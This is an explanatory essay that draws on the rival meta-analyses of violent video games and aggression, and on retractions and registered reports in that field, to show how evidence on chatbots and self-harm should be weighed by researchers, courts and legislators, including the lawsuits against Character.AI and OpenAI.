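Four out of five "best practices" experiments had fewer than 140 participants, so most were too small to reliably detect an effect even of the size Anderson estimated. Hilgard did not dispute the surveys and panel studies. He accepted that players of violent games were more aggressive on average, and thought there were too few panel studies to measure publication bias among them. Later meta-analyses of panel studies by Prescott and by Drummond included more studies, but their conclusions still differed.

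Replying to Hilgard, Sven Kepes, Brad Bushman and Anderson conceded that "selective publishing seems to have adversely affected our cumulative knowledge" but argued that the effect was only modestly overstated. They had removed outliers, applied trim-and-fill, averaged the five most precise studies and used a *selection model*, which gives extra weight to the kinds of results journals tend to reject. If journals publish only a quarter of non-significant studies, for example, each published one counts four times. In the earlier table, this weighting would bring the average of 0.12 back down to 0.08. But Kepes and colleagues had to assume the publication rates rather than estimate them from the data, and Hilgard doubted that the assumptions were severe enough.

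Hilgard's criticism of trim-and-fill is convincing, so the agreement among several mild corrections is weak evidence that the overstatement is modest. But his own estimates range from almost nothing to nearly three-quarters of Anderson's figure. After 2017 both camps accepted that the published experiments exaggerated the effect but disagreed about how much.

### Do the rival meta-analyses agree?

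In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games* (2019), Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele argued that the two sides were closer than they seemed. They blamed part of the conflict on the habit of reporting only an average effect and whether it is statistically significant. For example, one meta-analysis might give a correlation of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.11, and another might give 0.08, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.11. The first team would report that violent games have no significant effect and the second that they increase aggression, although the estimates are nearly the same.

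Mathur and VanderWeele instead estimated how the true effects vary between studies. They concluded from all the rival meta-analyses that violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the vast majority of settings, but that the effects are almost always quite small. Mathur later gave figures for Anderson's meta-analysis in a signed review on the annotation site Hypothes.is (2019). Using a selection model that estimates publication rates from the data, she put the average effect across all its studies at 0.14. She estimated that 100% of the true effects were above zero, 76% above 0.10 and 10% above 0.20.

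Aaron Drummond and James Sauer objected in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* that Mathur and VanderWeele had treated all the meta-analyses as equally sound, although Anderson's overstated the evidence. They also compared the corrected effects of violent games with the effects in meta-analyses of extrasensory perception, which are also small, positive and statistically significant. They called the extrasensory effects nonsense and argued that the effects of violent games are too small to have any practical meaning.

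Mathur wrote in her review that one of Drummond and Sauer's tests for publication bias was invalid because it assumed the same effect in every study. She also thought it far more plausible, before seeing the data, that games could affect aggression than that people could read minds, so the same correlation should persuade us more for games. And a small effect can matter if hundreds of millions of people play. Ferguson, who had written one of the meta-analyses, reviewed the same comment on Hypothes.is and mostly sided with Drummond and Sauer.

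Mathur is right that small effects can be important, but the comparison with extrasensory perception is still useful because it shows how large an effect ordinary research practices can produce when there is probably nothing to find. A meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.05 between chatbot use and self-harm would need to rule out the possibility that these practices produced it.

Neither side's calculations solve the problem of self-selection. Many of the averaged studies are surveys and panel studies, so even a correlation that is positive in most settings could arise because aggressive children choose violent games. Mathur and VanderWeele did not claim to have resolved such problems. Mathur also questioned whether experiments are better evidence, since in a typical one people play for half an hour and researchers then measure how much hot sauce they put on a stranger's food. She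 suggested that a good case-control study of people who had actually been violent might reveal more.

### The American Psychological Association's statements

The disagreement became a public policy matter when the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, set up a task force on violent games. After the task force reported in 2015, the Association adopted a resolution calling the link between violent games and aggressive behaviour "one of the most studied and best established", as quoted in Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*. The resolution did not extend this claim to violent crime. In 2017, the Association's own media psychology division asked politicians and journalists to stop linking violent games to serious violence.

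In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, Ferguson and two colleagues then tried to repeat the task force's meta-analysis. They had difficulty because some of the included studies did not appear to contain relevant data and many available studies had been left out. Their own analysis found a negligible link with aggressive behaviour, small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and a stronger one with desensitisation, meaning weaker reactions to violence. They also found larger effects in studies with poorer methods and those whose researchers seemed to expect a positive result.

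Ferguson had an obvious stake in that conclusion, but other researchers can check whether a study contains the data a meta-analysis takes from it. An official body should have made this check easy.

In March 2020, the Association revised its resolution. It reaffirmed a small, reliable association between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence for a causal link with violent behaviour. The task force had not blamed games for crime in 2015 either, but the revised resolution made the distinction between aggression and violence much clearer. A public statement on chatbots would need to be just as clear about whether it concerns loneliness, suicidal thoughts or deaths.

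### Retractions and registered reports

All of these corrections depend on the published numbers being genuine. In 2017 *Communication Research* retracted a paper by Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman, which had reported that playing a shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller made people more accurate with a realistic gun. Patrick Markey and Malte Elson had noticed irregularities in the data, and the original records were no longer available to resolve them. Bushman later repeated the experiment with new participants and reported a similar result. Also in 2017, *Gifted Child Quarterly* retracted a paper Bushman had co-authored on violent cartoons and children's performance in verbal tasks. Hilgard had questioned its results, and the journal could not verify the data.

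Neither paper measured aggression, so removing them would hardly change the averages in dispute. But a single bad study can change an average substantially. Suppose 40 sound studies of 100 people each have an average correlation of 0.06, and a meta-analyst adds a study of 500 people with a false correlation of 0.50. The average, weighted by sample size, rises to 0.11. Many meta-analyses are used for years, so someone has to check whether any of the included studies have since been retracted and, if so, recalculate the average without them.

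Registered reports reduce publication bias because journals accept them before the results are known. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein used this format in 2019 for *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*. They surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, and asked a parent or carer of each one about the teenager's aggressive behaviour. They used official content ratings, rather than the players' opinions, to measure how violent the games were. They found no association between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour.

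The study surveyed people at a single time, and confounding can hide an effect as well as create one, so it could not establish that violent games are harmless. The study still matters because the journal would have published the opposite result just as readily. Johannes et al. (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters*, noted that research with fully open methods has tended to agree with the meta-analyses that find little effect. According to R-bloggers, only a collection of registered reports can be expected to have no publication bias, and in that case an uncorrected average performs better than any correction.

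Researchers have continued to disagree even where the data are open. David Lacko and colleagues followed Czech adolescents for two years and concluded in 2024 that there was little evidence that violent games affected aggression or empathy. Zhaojun Teng and Bushman downloaded the data, analysed them differently and called that conclusion unwarranted. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied with further analyses of the same data in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*.

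The disagreement was partly about how to score a teenager who plays several games. Lacko and colleagues had used the most violent game each participant named, while Teng and Bushman used the average violence multiplied by playing time. Both choices have drawbacks. With averaging, for example, a boy who plays two very violent games (5 points each) and one mild game (1 point) has a lower average than a boy who plays a single game worth 4 points.

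Lacko and colleagues tested several scoring methods and found that 4% to 5% of the estimates gained or lost significance, compared with 9% under the scores that Teng and Bushman used. They also reported errors in those scores. For example, one participant's games had ratings of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the file listed 4. For decades, opponents in the debate over violent media could not settle such points because they rarely had each other's data.

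### Meta-analyses of chatbots

Researchers have published many meta-analyses of chatbots and mental health, mostly with encouraging results. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials in people aged roughly 15 to 39. Chatbots reduced distress by an average of 0.35 standard deviations and depressive symptoms by 0.43.

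Feng and colleagues' meta-analysis shares some faults with the violent-game literature. It excluded conference abstracts and preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), which are among the most likely places to find disappointing results. For depression, Egger's test suggested bias. Trim-and-fill added no studies, but this gives little reassurance because the method often misses real bias.

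*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. All the chatbots used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depressive symptoms fell by 0.40 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, but anxiety did not change significantly. Seven of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and one had only eight people in its chatbot group.

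In a trial with 40 people in each group, only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more is statistically significant. A trial of that size that found the average benefit of 0.40 would therefore have reported a non-significant result, and might have been harder to publish. The comparison groups also matter, because they received a book, ordinary care or a place on a waiting list, and people who know they are waiting for help may report less improvement than people who have just received it.

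We can also learn little about Character.AI or ChatGPT from these results, because eight of the ten trials used *retrieval-based* chatbots, which choose from replies that someone has written in advance. Such a chatbot can declare its love or encourage a user to keep a secret only if its designers wrote the line. Yuan, Dong and colleagues searched again in August 2026 and found no further trials that met their criteria. Feng and colleagues likewise called the evidence on *generative* chatbots, which compose their own replies, inconclusive. Neither team calculated an average effect on self-harm.

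The evidence on companionship is weaker. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, found that research on companion chatbots relied more on interviews and observational studies, and less on randomised trials, than research on therapeutic chatbots. It treats dependence and the loss of human contact as documented harms in some groups, but reports that nobody has yet measured how much chatbots contribute to either in the population.

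*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a meta-analysis of studies of older people, reports that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations and depressive symptoms by 0.46. But these figures come from comparing the same people before and after they used a device, without a control group, because only six of the 17 studies had enough data to compare groups. People often join such a study when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel better some weeks later without any device.

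The funnel plot looked symmetrical and Egger's test showed no sign of bias, but neither check can detect a bias that shifts every study's result by the same amount. If natural recovery adds 0.2 standard deviations to each result, the whole funnel moves to one side and stays symmetrical.

*Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of social robots for older people, did find a lopsided funnel plot, but suggests that missing studies may not be the cause, because robots designed to reduce loneliness are unlikely to increase it much. But whether these robots increase loneliness is part of what researchers are trying to find out. Studies in which a robot made no difference could also be missing, even if no robot ever made anyone lonelier.

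Counting how many reviews reach the same conclusion can also mislead, because ten favourable reviews may rest on the same few favourable trials. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* examined 14 reviews and found that they had included 107 articles a total of 195 times. Some pairs of reviews shared no articles, while the most similar pair had an overlap of 44%.

### Combining studies of chatbots and self-harm

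Anyone combining studies of self-harm should register a plan before looking at the results, as Drummond and colleagues did for panel studies of games. The plan should state which studies count, which result to take from each and which corrections to use. It should keep randomised trials apart from surveys, since averaging the two would mix the effect of chatbots with self-selection.

It also needs a rule for trials in which hardly anyone harms themselves. If one of 100 chatbot users attempts suicide and none of 100 other people do, calculating the relative risk means dividing by zero. Researchers commonly add half a case to each group's counts, which gives a relative risk of 3. Adding a tenth of a case instead gives 11. Because this choice can make a single attempt look like a modest or an enormous danger, researchers should use a method that works with the original counts.

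The next step is to search for unpublished studies. The pooled antidepressant trials were informative partly because manufacturers had to give the FDA all their results, including unpublished ones. A chatbot company that tests a new safeguard on its users may withhold an embarrassing result, while an academic may find it easier to publish an alarming one. If both happen, the funnel plot could look symmetrical even though the ordinary results in the middle are missing. Publicly registering every trial, including those run by companies, would at least show which results were never published.

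The researchers should publish the numbers they took from each study and their reasons for excluding others, so that critics can correct an error or try a different rule for selecting studies without starting again. People who do not know the results should judge the quality of the studies, to avoid a dispute like the one over Anderson's "best practices".

Researchers who disagree can also plan a study together before collecting data. Hilgard announced on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone, that he was preparing a joint registered report on violent games with Douglas Gentile of Iowa State University, where Anderson also worked. He wrote that he would have "a lot of crow to eat" if they found an effect. For chatbots, a researcher who expects harm and one who expects benefit could agree on the sample, the questions about self-harm and the result that would change each of their minds. Several teams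 could then run the same design, and nobody combining their results would need to guess at missing studies.

Without such cooperation, each side can keep producing its own meta-analysis. *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices* describes how medical researchers had this problem in the 1970s, when rival teams reached opposite conclusions about whether steroids cause bleeding in the stomach and gut. The paper reports the results of doing a single meta-analysis in 9,216 ways, varying which trials to include and how to combine them. Reporting the results for every defensible combination of such choices in chatbot research would show whether a finding that chatbots do or do not increase self-harm depends on a few particular choices.

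Replication Index warns that running many methods often produces inconsistent results and no clear conclusion. Researchers should therefore leave out any method whose assumptions the data contradict, such as regression-based correction on 12 trials of nearly equal size, or trim-and-fill when almost every published result is significant. If the remaining analyses still range from no effect to a doubling of risk, the published studies cannot settle the question, and the money would be better spent on a large registered trial than on another meta-analysis.

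## From an average effect to a verdict: scientists, courts and regulators

Suppose researchers agreed that 1.99% of teenagers who use companion chatbots attempt suicide each year, compared with 1.90% of those who don't. The relative risk is only 1.05, but if 10 million teenagers use the chatbots, and the chatbots are responsible for the difference, they cause 9,000 suicide attempts a year.

VanderWeele (2019), in *Video Games, Violence, Media, and Suicide*, argues that small effects of violent games add up across millions of players, and that a small average effect is compatible with a large effect on particular people. In the chatbot example, all 9,000 attempts could come from 100,000 susceptible users whose risk rose by nine percentage points, while nothing changed for the other 9.9 million. An average can also hide benefits. VanderWeele reports that portrayals of suicide in films and television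 increased suicides in about two-thirds of settings, but may have been moderately protective in about one in five.

Sceptics reply that errors also add up across millions of people. Aaron Drummond and James Sauer had this in mind when they compared the effects of violent games with those of extrasensory perception. Suppose that 11% of teenagers who use chatbots are vulnerable, compared with 10% of those who don't, and that 10% of vulnerable teenagers and 1% of others attempt suicide each year. Even if the chatbot were harmless, the rates would be the same 1.99% for users and 1.90% for non-users, and it would have caused none of the 9,000 extra attempts.

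One of VanderWeele's examples is open to this objection. He cites an estimate of 103 additional adolescent suicides after the release of *13 Reasons Why* and argues that nobody should dismiss those deaths because the effect is "small". He is right if the series caused the deaths, but Daniel Romer found no effect on boys after adjusting for the school year and the longer-term trend.

VanderWeele thinks the research on average effects is equally compatible with violent games playing an important part in a mass shooting and with their being irrelevant. Like his co-author Maya Mathur, he recommends a case-control study, and his would look at people who carried out mass shootings.

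### Whether a chatbot can cause self-harm, and whether it did

American courts usually divide causation into two questions. *General causation* is whether an exposure can cause a given kind of harm, and *specific causation* is whether it caused that harm in a particular person. A jury might accept that asbestos causes lung cancer and still conclude that one man's cancer came from smoking.

Lawyers sometimes use a relative risk (RR) from population studies to estimate the probability of specific causation:

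probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

If 200 of 10,000 users harm themselves, and 100 of 10,000 otherwise identical non-users do, the relative risk is 2. About 100 of those 200 users would have harmed themselves anyway, so the probability that the chatbot caused any one injury is 50%.

| Relative risk | Of 100 injured users, how many would have been injured anyway | Probability of causation |
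|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 67 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 33 | 67% |

A plaintiff in a civil suit has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Some courts have therefore required a relative risk above 2 when a case depends on population studies, as a federal appeals court did in 1995 in a case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. If courts applied that rule strictly, a company whose product raised every user's risk by 50% would never have to pay, even though the product had caused a third of its users' injuries.

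In *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000), the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained to lawyers why the formula need not give the true probability. One reason is that it counts only additional cases. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 distressed teenagers would attempt suicide in November without a chatbot, but in March with one. The total for the year is the same, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the chatbot hastened every attempt. The formula also fails if a chatbot helps some people and harms others. If the chatbot prevents 10 of the 20 attempts but leads 10 other teenagers to attempt suicide, the relative risk is again 1, yet the chatbot caused half of the attempts.

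Self-selection, by contrast, makes the result too high. In the earlier example of a harmless chatbot with a relative risk of 3.7, the formula gives 73% when the true probability is zero. In the example where the chatbot made high-risk users worse, the relative risk was 5.3 and the formula gives 81%, but the chatbot caused only 25 of the 80 cases, or 31%.

A jury has to decide what happened to one person, which even an accurate relative risk for a group can't settle. The chat log, medical history and timing can all move the probability in a particular case above or below the average. The same conversations can also raise more than one causal question. After a man killed his mother and himself, federal judge Richard Seeborg let two suits against OpenAI over the deaths proceed in parallel. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether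 it caused the son's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

### The game studies in the Supreme Court

The most important legal test of the research on violent games was *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale and rental of violent games to minors, and the US Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two. Because the law restricted speech, the state had to show that the games caused a real problem and that the ban was necessary to solve it.

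California relied on research by Craig Anderson and others. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found that most of these studies showed correlation rather than causation and had serious flaws. He also pointed to Anderson's testimony that the effects of violent games were about the same size as those of violent television, and that children showed similar effects after watching Bugs Bunny cartoons. If so, the state had no good reason to single out games. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, had read the same literature and thought the legislature was entitled to rely on the experts who saw a danger.

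The Court decided that the state had not met a very demanding standard, without finding that games were harmless. A family suing over an injury faces a lower standard. But *Brown* could matter for laws that restrict chatbots if courts come to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case declined to do so at that early stage.

### The 2026 verdict on social media

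On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M., who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jurors also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026). Law360 reported that Snap and TikTok had settled shortly before the trial.

The plaintiff's side had first needed the judge to let its scientists testify. Judge Carolyn Kuhl admitted 10 of the 11 experts on general causation (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). Under California's *Sargon* test, a judge examines whether an expert's opinion has enough scientific support for a jury to hear it, not whether the opinion is correct. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) compares this test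 to the *Daubert* standard in federal courts. Kuhl then refused to decide the claims without a trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

Other judges have been stricter. In March 2026 a federal court in California excluded the families' general-causation experts in more than 100 cases that blamed heavy metals in baby food for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (Winston & Strawn, *A Recipe for Exclusion*, 2026). In the federal litigation over social media, the companies lost key expert opinions, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) complains that some judges leave it to juries to decide whether an expert's method is reliable. The law firm often defends manufacturers, but the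 concern is fair, because jurors are unlikely to notice that a panel study measured exposure and outcome in the same survey.

Specific causation was disputed separately. After the verdict, Kuhl ruled that in later cases the companies could present evidence of other possible causes of a plaintiff's distress, such as a sexual assault, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Other possible causes raise the same problem here as confounding does in a study, but for one person.

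The verdict shows that a jury can find causation while researchers still disagree about it. It isn't strong evidence that social media harms teenagers in general, because the jurors decided one woman's case and also saw internal company documents unrelated to population studies.

### Where the chatbot suits stand

No court has decided whether Character.AI caused a death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that the judge in the Setzer case let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward, but the parties settled before a court ruled on their merits. The January 2026 settlement also covered several other families' suits. Its terms are secret, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The Florida court then dismissed the Setzer case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen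 the suit, JURIST reports.

The suits against OpenAI are still in progress. In February 2026, a California judge ordered many of them, including the Raine family's, to proceed together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules on defective products don't apply. In the Raine case, it also blames the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

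States have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not.

### How a family could win without population studies

The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. None of these requires the family to show that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

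A plaintiff claiming defective design tries to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that the company could have built a safer one at reasonable cost. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists what courts examine: warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. The relevant comparison is therefore with the same conversation on a safer chatbot, not with life without a chatbot. A company could cause a death in this sense even if its product prevented more deaths than it caused. OpenAI's own tests, in which a later version of GPT-5 performed better in long conversations about suicide, could help a family argue that a safer design was possible.

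In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and that a proper warning would have made a difference. Internal emails and test results are the natural evidence for the first part. For the second, a mother could testify that she would have deleted the app if she had known about the danger.

The family still has to prove that the defect contributed to the death, and population studies would help most with this. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that Kuhl asked lawyers whether plaintiffs might testify that social media had distressed them even if she excluded every expert on general causation. In litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, a court had barred patients from testifying that the drug gave them diabetes. The cases differ because someone can notice that a message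 upset her but cannot feel a pill causing diabetes. But it is much harder for her to know what would have happened months later without the app, and a person who has died cannot testify about either.

A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers often has an easier task because it may not need to prove that anyone was injured. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading the public about its platforms' safety and endangering children, according to After Babel.

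### Acting before the evidence is complete

Legislators can't wait for a settlement or a verdict, and researchers disagree about how much evidence legislators need. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University think the usual threshold of evidence rewards companies for obstructing research. In a paper in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, they describe a cycle in which companies withhold data, independent scientists cannot produce causal evidence in time, and the companies cite the lack of evidence to resist regulation.

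Orben and Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm justifies testing a remedy, and would require less evidence when a company obstructs research and conceals its own safety tests. They also want public registries of harms, and death records that note any involvement of AI.

Companies now have no reason to share data, and the proposal gives them one. It is also fairly modest, since the lower threshold applies only to testing a remedy. The registries, like the Human Line Project's form, would be useful for finding cases to investigate, but not for estimating how common harm is.

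Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health, argues that enough evidence already exists. In his newsletter, After Babel, he and his colleagues present seven lines of evidence. Three consist of testimony from young people, from the adults around them and from company insiders. The other four are surveys, panel studies, randomised trials and natural experiments. In 32 of the trials, people cut back on social media, and a meta-analysis found that their symptoms of depression and anxiety declined substantially. The natural experiments compare places that got fast internet early with places that got it late.

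Several independent lines of evidence would be much stronger than one. If each of four had a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting harm, all four would be wrong about once in 600 times. But if the same error affected them all, the chance that all four were wrong would still be 20%. Surveys and panel studies share the problem of self-selection, and the same alarming news stories may have influenced what both parents and teenagers report. The trials and natural experiments deserve more weight because they have different weaknesses.

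Haidt and colleagues also cite a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which girls who spent at least five hours a day on social media had 2.65 times light users' risk of depression. A lawyer who put that figure into the formula would get a 62% probability of causation. But the girls answered the survey only once, so self-selection may have inflated the figure. Haidt and colleagues say their evidence does not prove any particular plaintiff's case.

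They distinguish between whether a product is dangerous and whether it harms a whole population, and this distinction suits companion chatbots well. The rest of their case is harder to apply to chatbots, because chatbot research has testimony and surveys but no trials or natural experiments that measure self-harm.

Andrew Przybylski, who ran the registered report on violent games, is more worried about policies based on overstated evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three American reports on social media and teenagers, published within 18 months of each other. The Surgeon General's office recommended stricter limits on children's access. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not support a causal conclusion about the whole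 population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The American Psychological Association concluded that social media is not inherently good or bad for young people. Together, the reports cited 617 scientific articles, but they shared fewer than 1% of their sources.

Such a small overlap suggests that the choice of studies influenced the advice, although the reports also differed in purpose and ranged from 6 to 287 pages. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that poor summaries can lead to useless or harmful policies and reduce trust in science. They also cite an analysis that found selective and outdated references in court filings against social media companies, so a jury may also get a one-sided view of the research.

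By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed laws on chatbots, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The report accepts that there is little evidence of a causal link at the population level, but recommends legislation anyway because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies have not shown that they will protect users voluntarily. Its proposals include rules on design rather than content, compulsory disclosure of safety information, and a review of each law's effects. The review is especially valuable because it would let legislators correct a mistake.

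### Evidence that chatbots help suicidal users

Some critics think suing companies will lead to more deaths. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* discusses an argument by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. They argue that a company that can be sued over any conversation that ends badly will program its chatbot to recite a crisis line's number or end the conversation. A user who already knows the number may feel dismissed and stop looking for help. Miers and Yeh would instead give some protection from liability to companies that try to support distressed users.

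Their best-known evidence of benefit is a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. These accounts should be judged the same way as the families' accounts of harm. The students may be right, but they can't know what would have happened without the app, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. At the national suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, we would expect fewer than one death a year among 1,000 people, and only one or two at ten times that rate. Most of the 30 were therefore probably describing relief from suicidal thoughts rather than a death that Replika prevented. Anyone who counts suicidal thoughts as a harm of chatbots should also count that relief as a benefit.

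Techdirt also mentions that in RAND's survey, more than 92% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful. Satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, since users would probably rate a flattering chatbot highly too.

The prediction that companies will become too cautious is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, newer versions of chatbots stopped recommending outside help sooner than older ones, even as lawsuits multiplied. But the audit did not test the apps themselves, and a large verdict could change companies' behaviour. Protecting companies from lawsuits would also hinder research, because many of the internal documents that Haidt and colleagues rely on became public through litigation.

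### The cost of being wrong

Scientists, courts and legislators use different thresholds partly because their mistakes have different consequences. By convention, a researcher accepts a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. A civil jury needs only to find causation more likely than not, a standard that treats wrongly making a company pay as about as bad as wrongly denying a family compensation. Legislators have no fixed threshold, and the right one depends on the law they are considering.

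The table below uses invented figures for 1 million teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support, and assumes that nobody knows whether the chatbots do them more harm or more good. It shows how many suicide attempts each measure would prevent or cause in a year.

| Measure | Prevents, if chatbots are harmful overall | Causes, if chatbots are helpful overall | Worthwhile if the probability of overall harm is above |
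|---|---|---|---|
| Require safer replies | 300 | 20 | 6% |
| Ban minors | 500 | 200 | 29% |
| End every conversation that mentions suicide | 100 | 200 | 67% |

The last column is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both costs. For the ban, that is 200 / (500 + 200), or 29%. A legislator who thought there was a 40% chance that chatbots are harmful overall should therefore require safer replies and ban minors, but not make chatbots end every conversation about suicide. Even if Miers and Yeh are right about the danger of abrupt endings, that is not an argument against all regulation.

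If there were no evidence of benefit, the middle column would contain only zeros, and any measure would seem worth trying. The calculation leaves out harms other than suicide attempts, such as the loss of privacy from age checks and the loneliness of teenagers who lose a companion. If a ban prevented 50 attempts instead of 500, perhaps because most teenagers evaded it, the threshold would rise from 29% to 80%.
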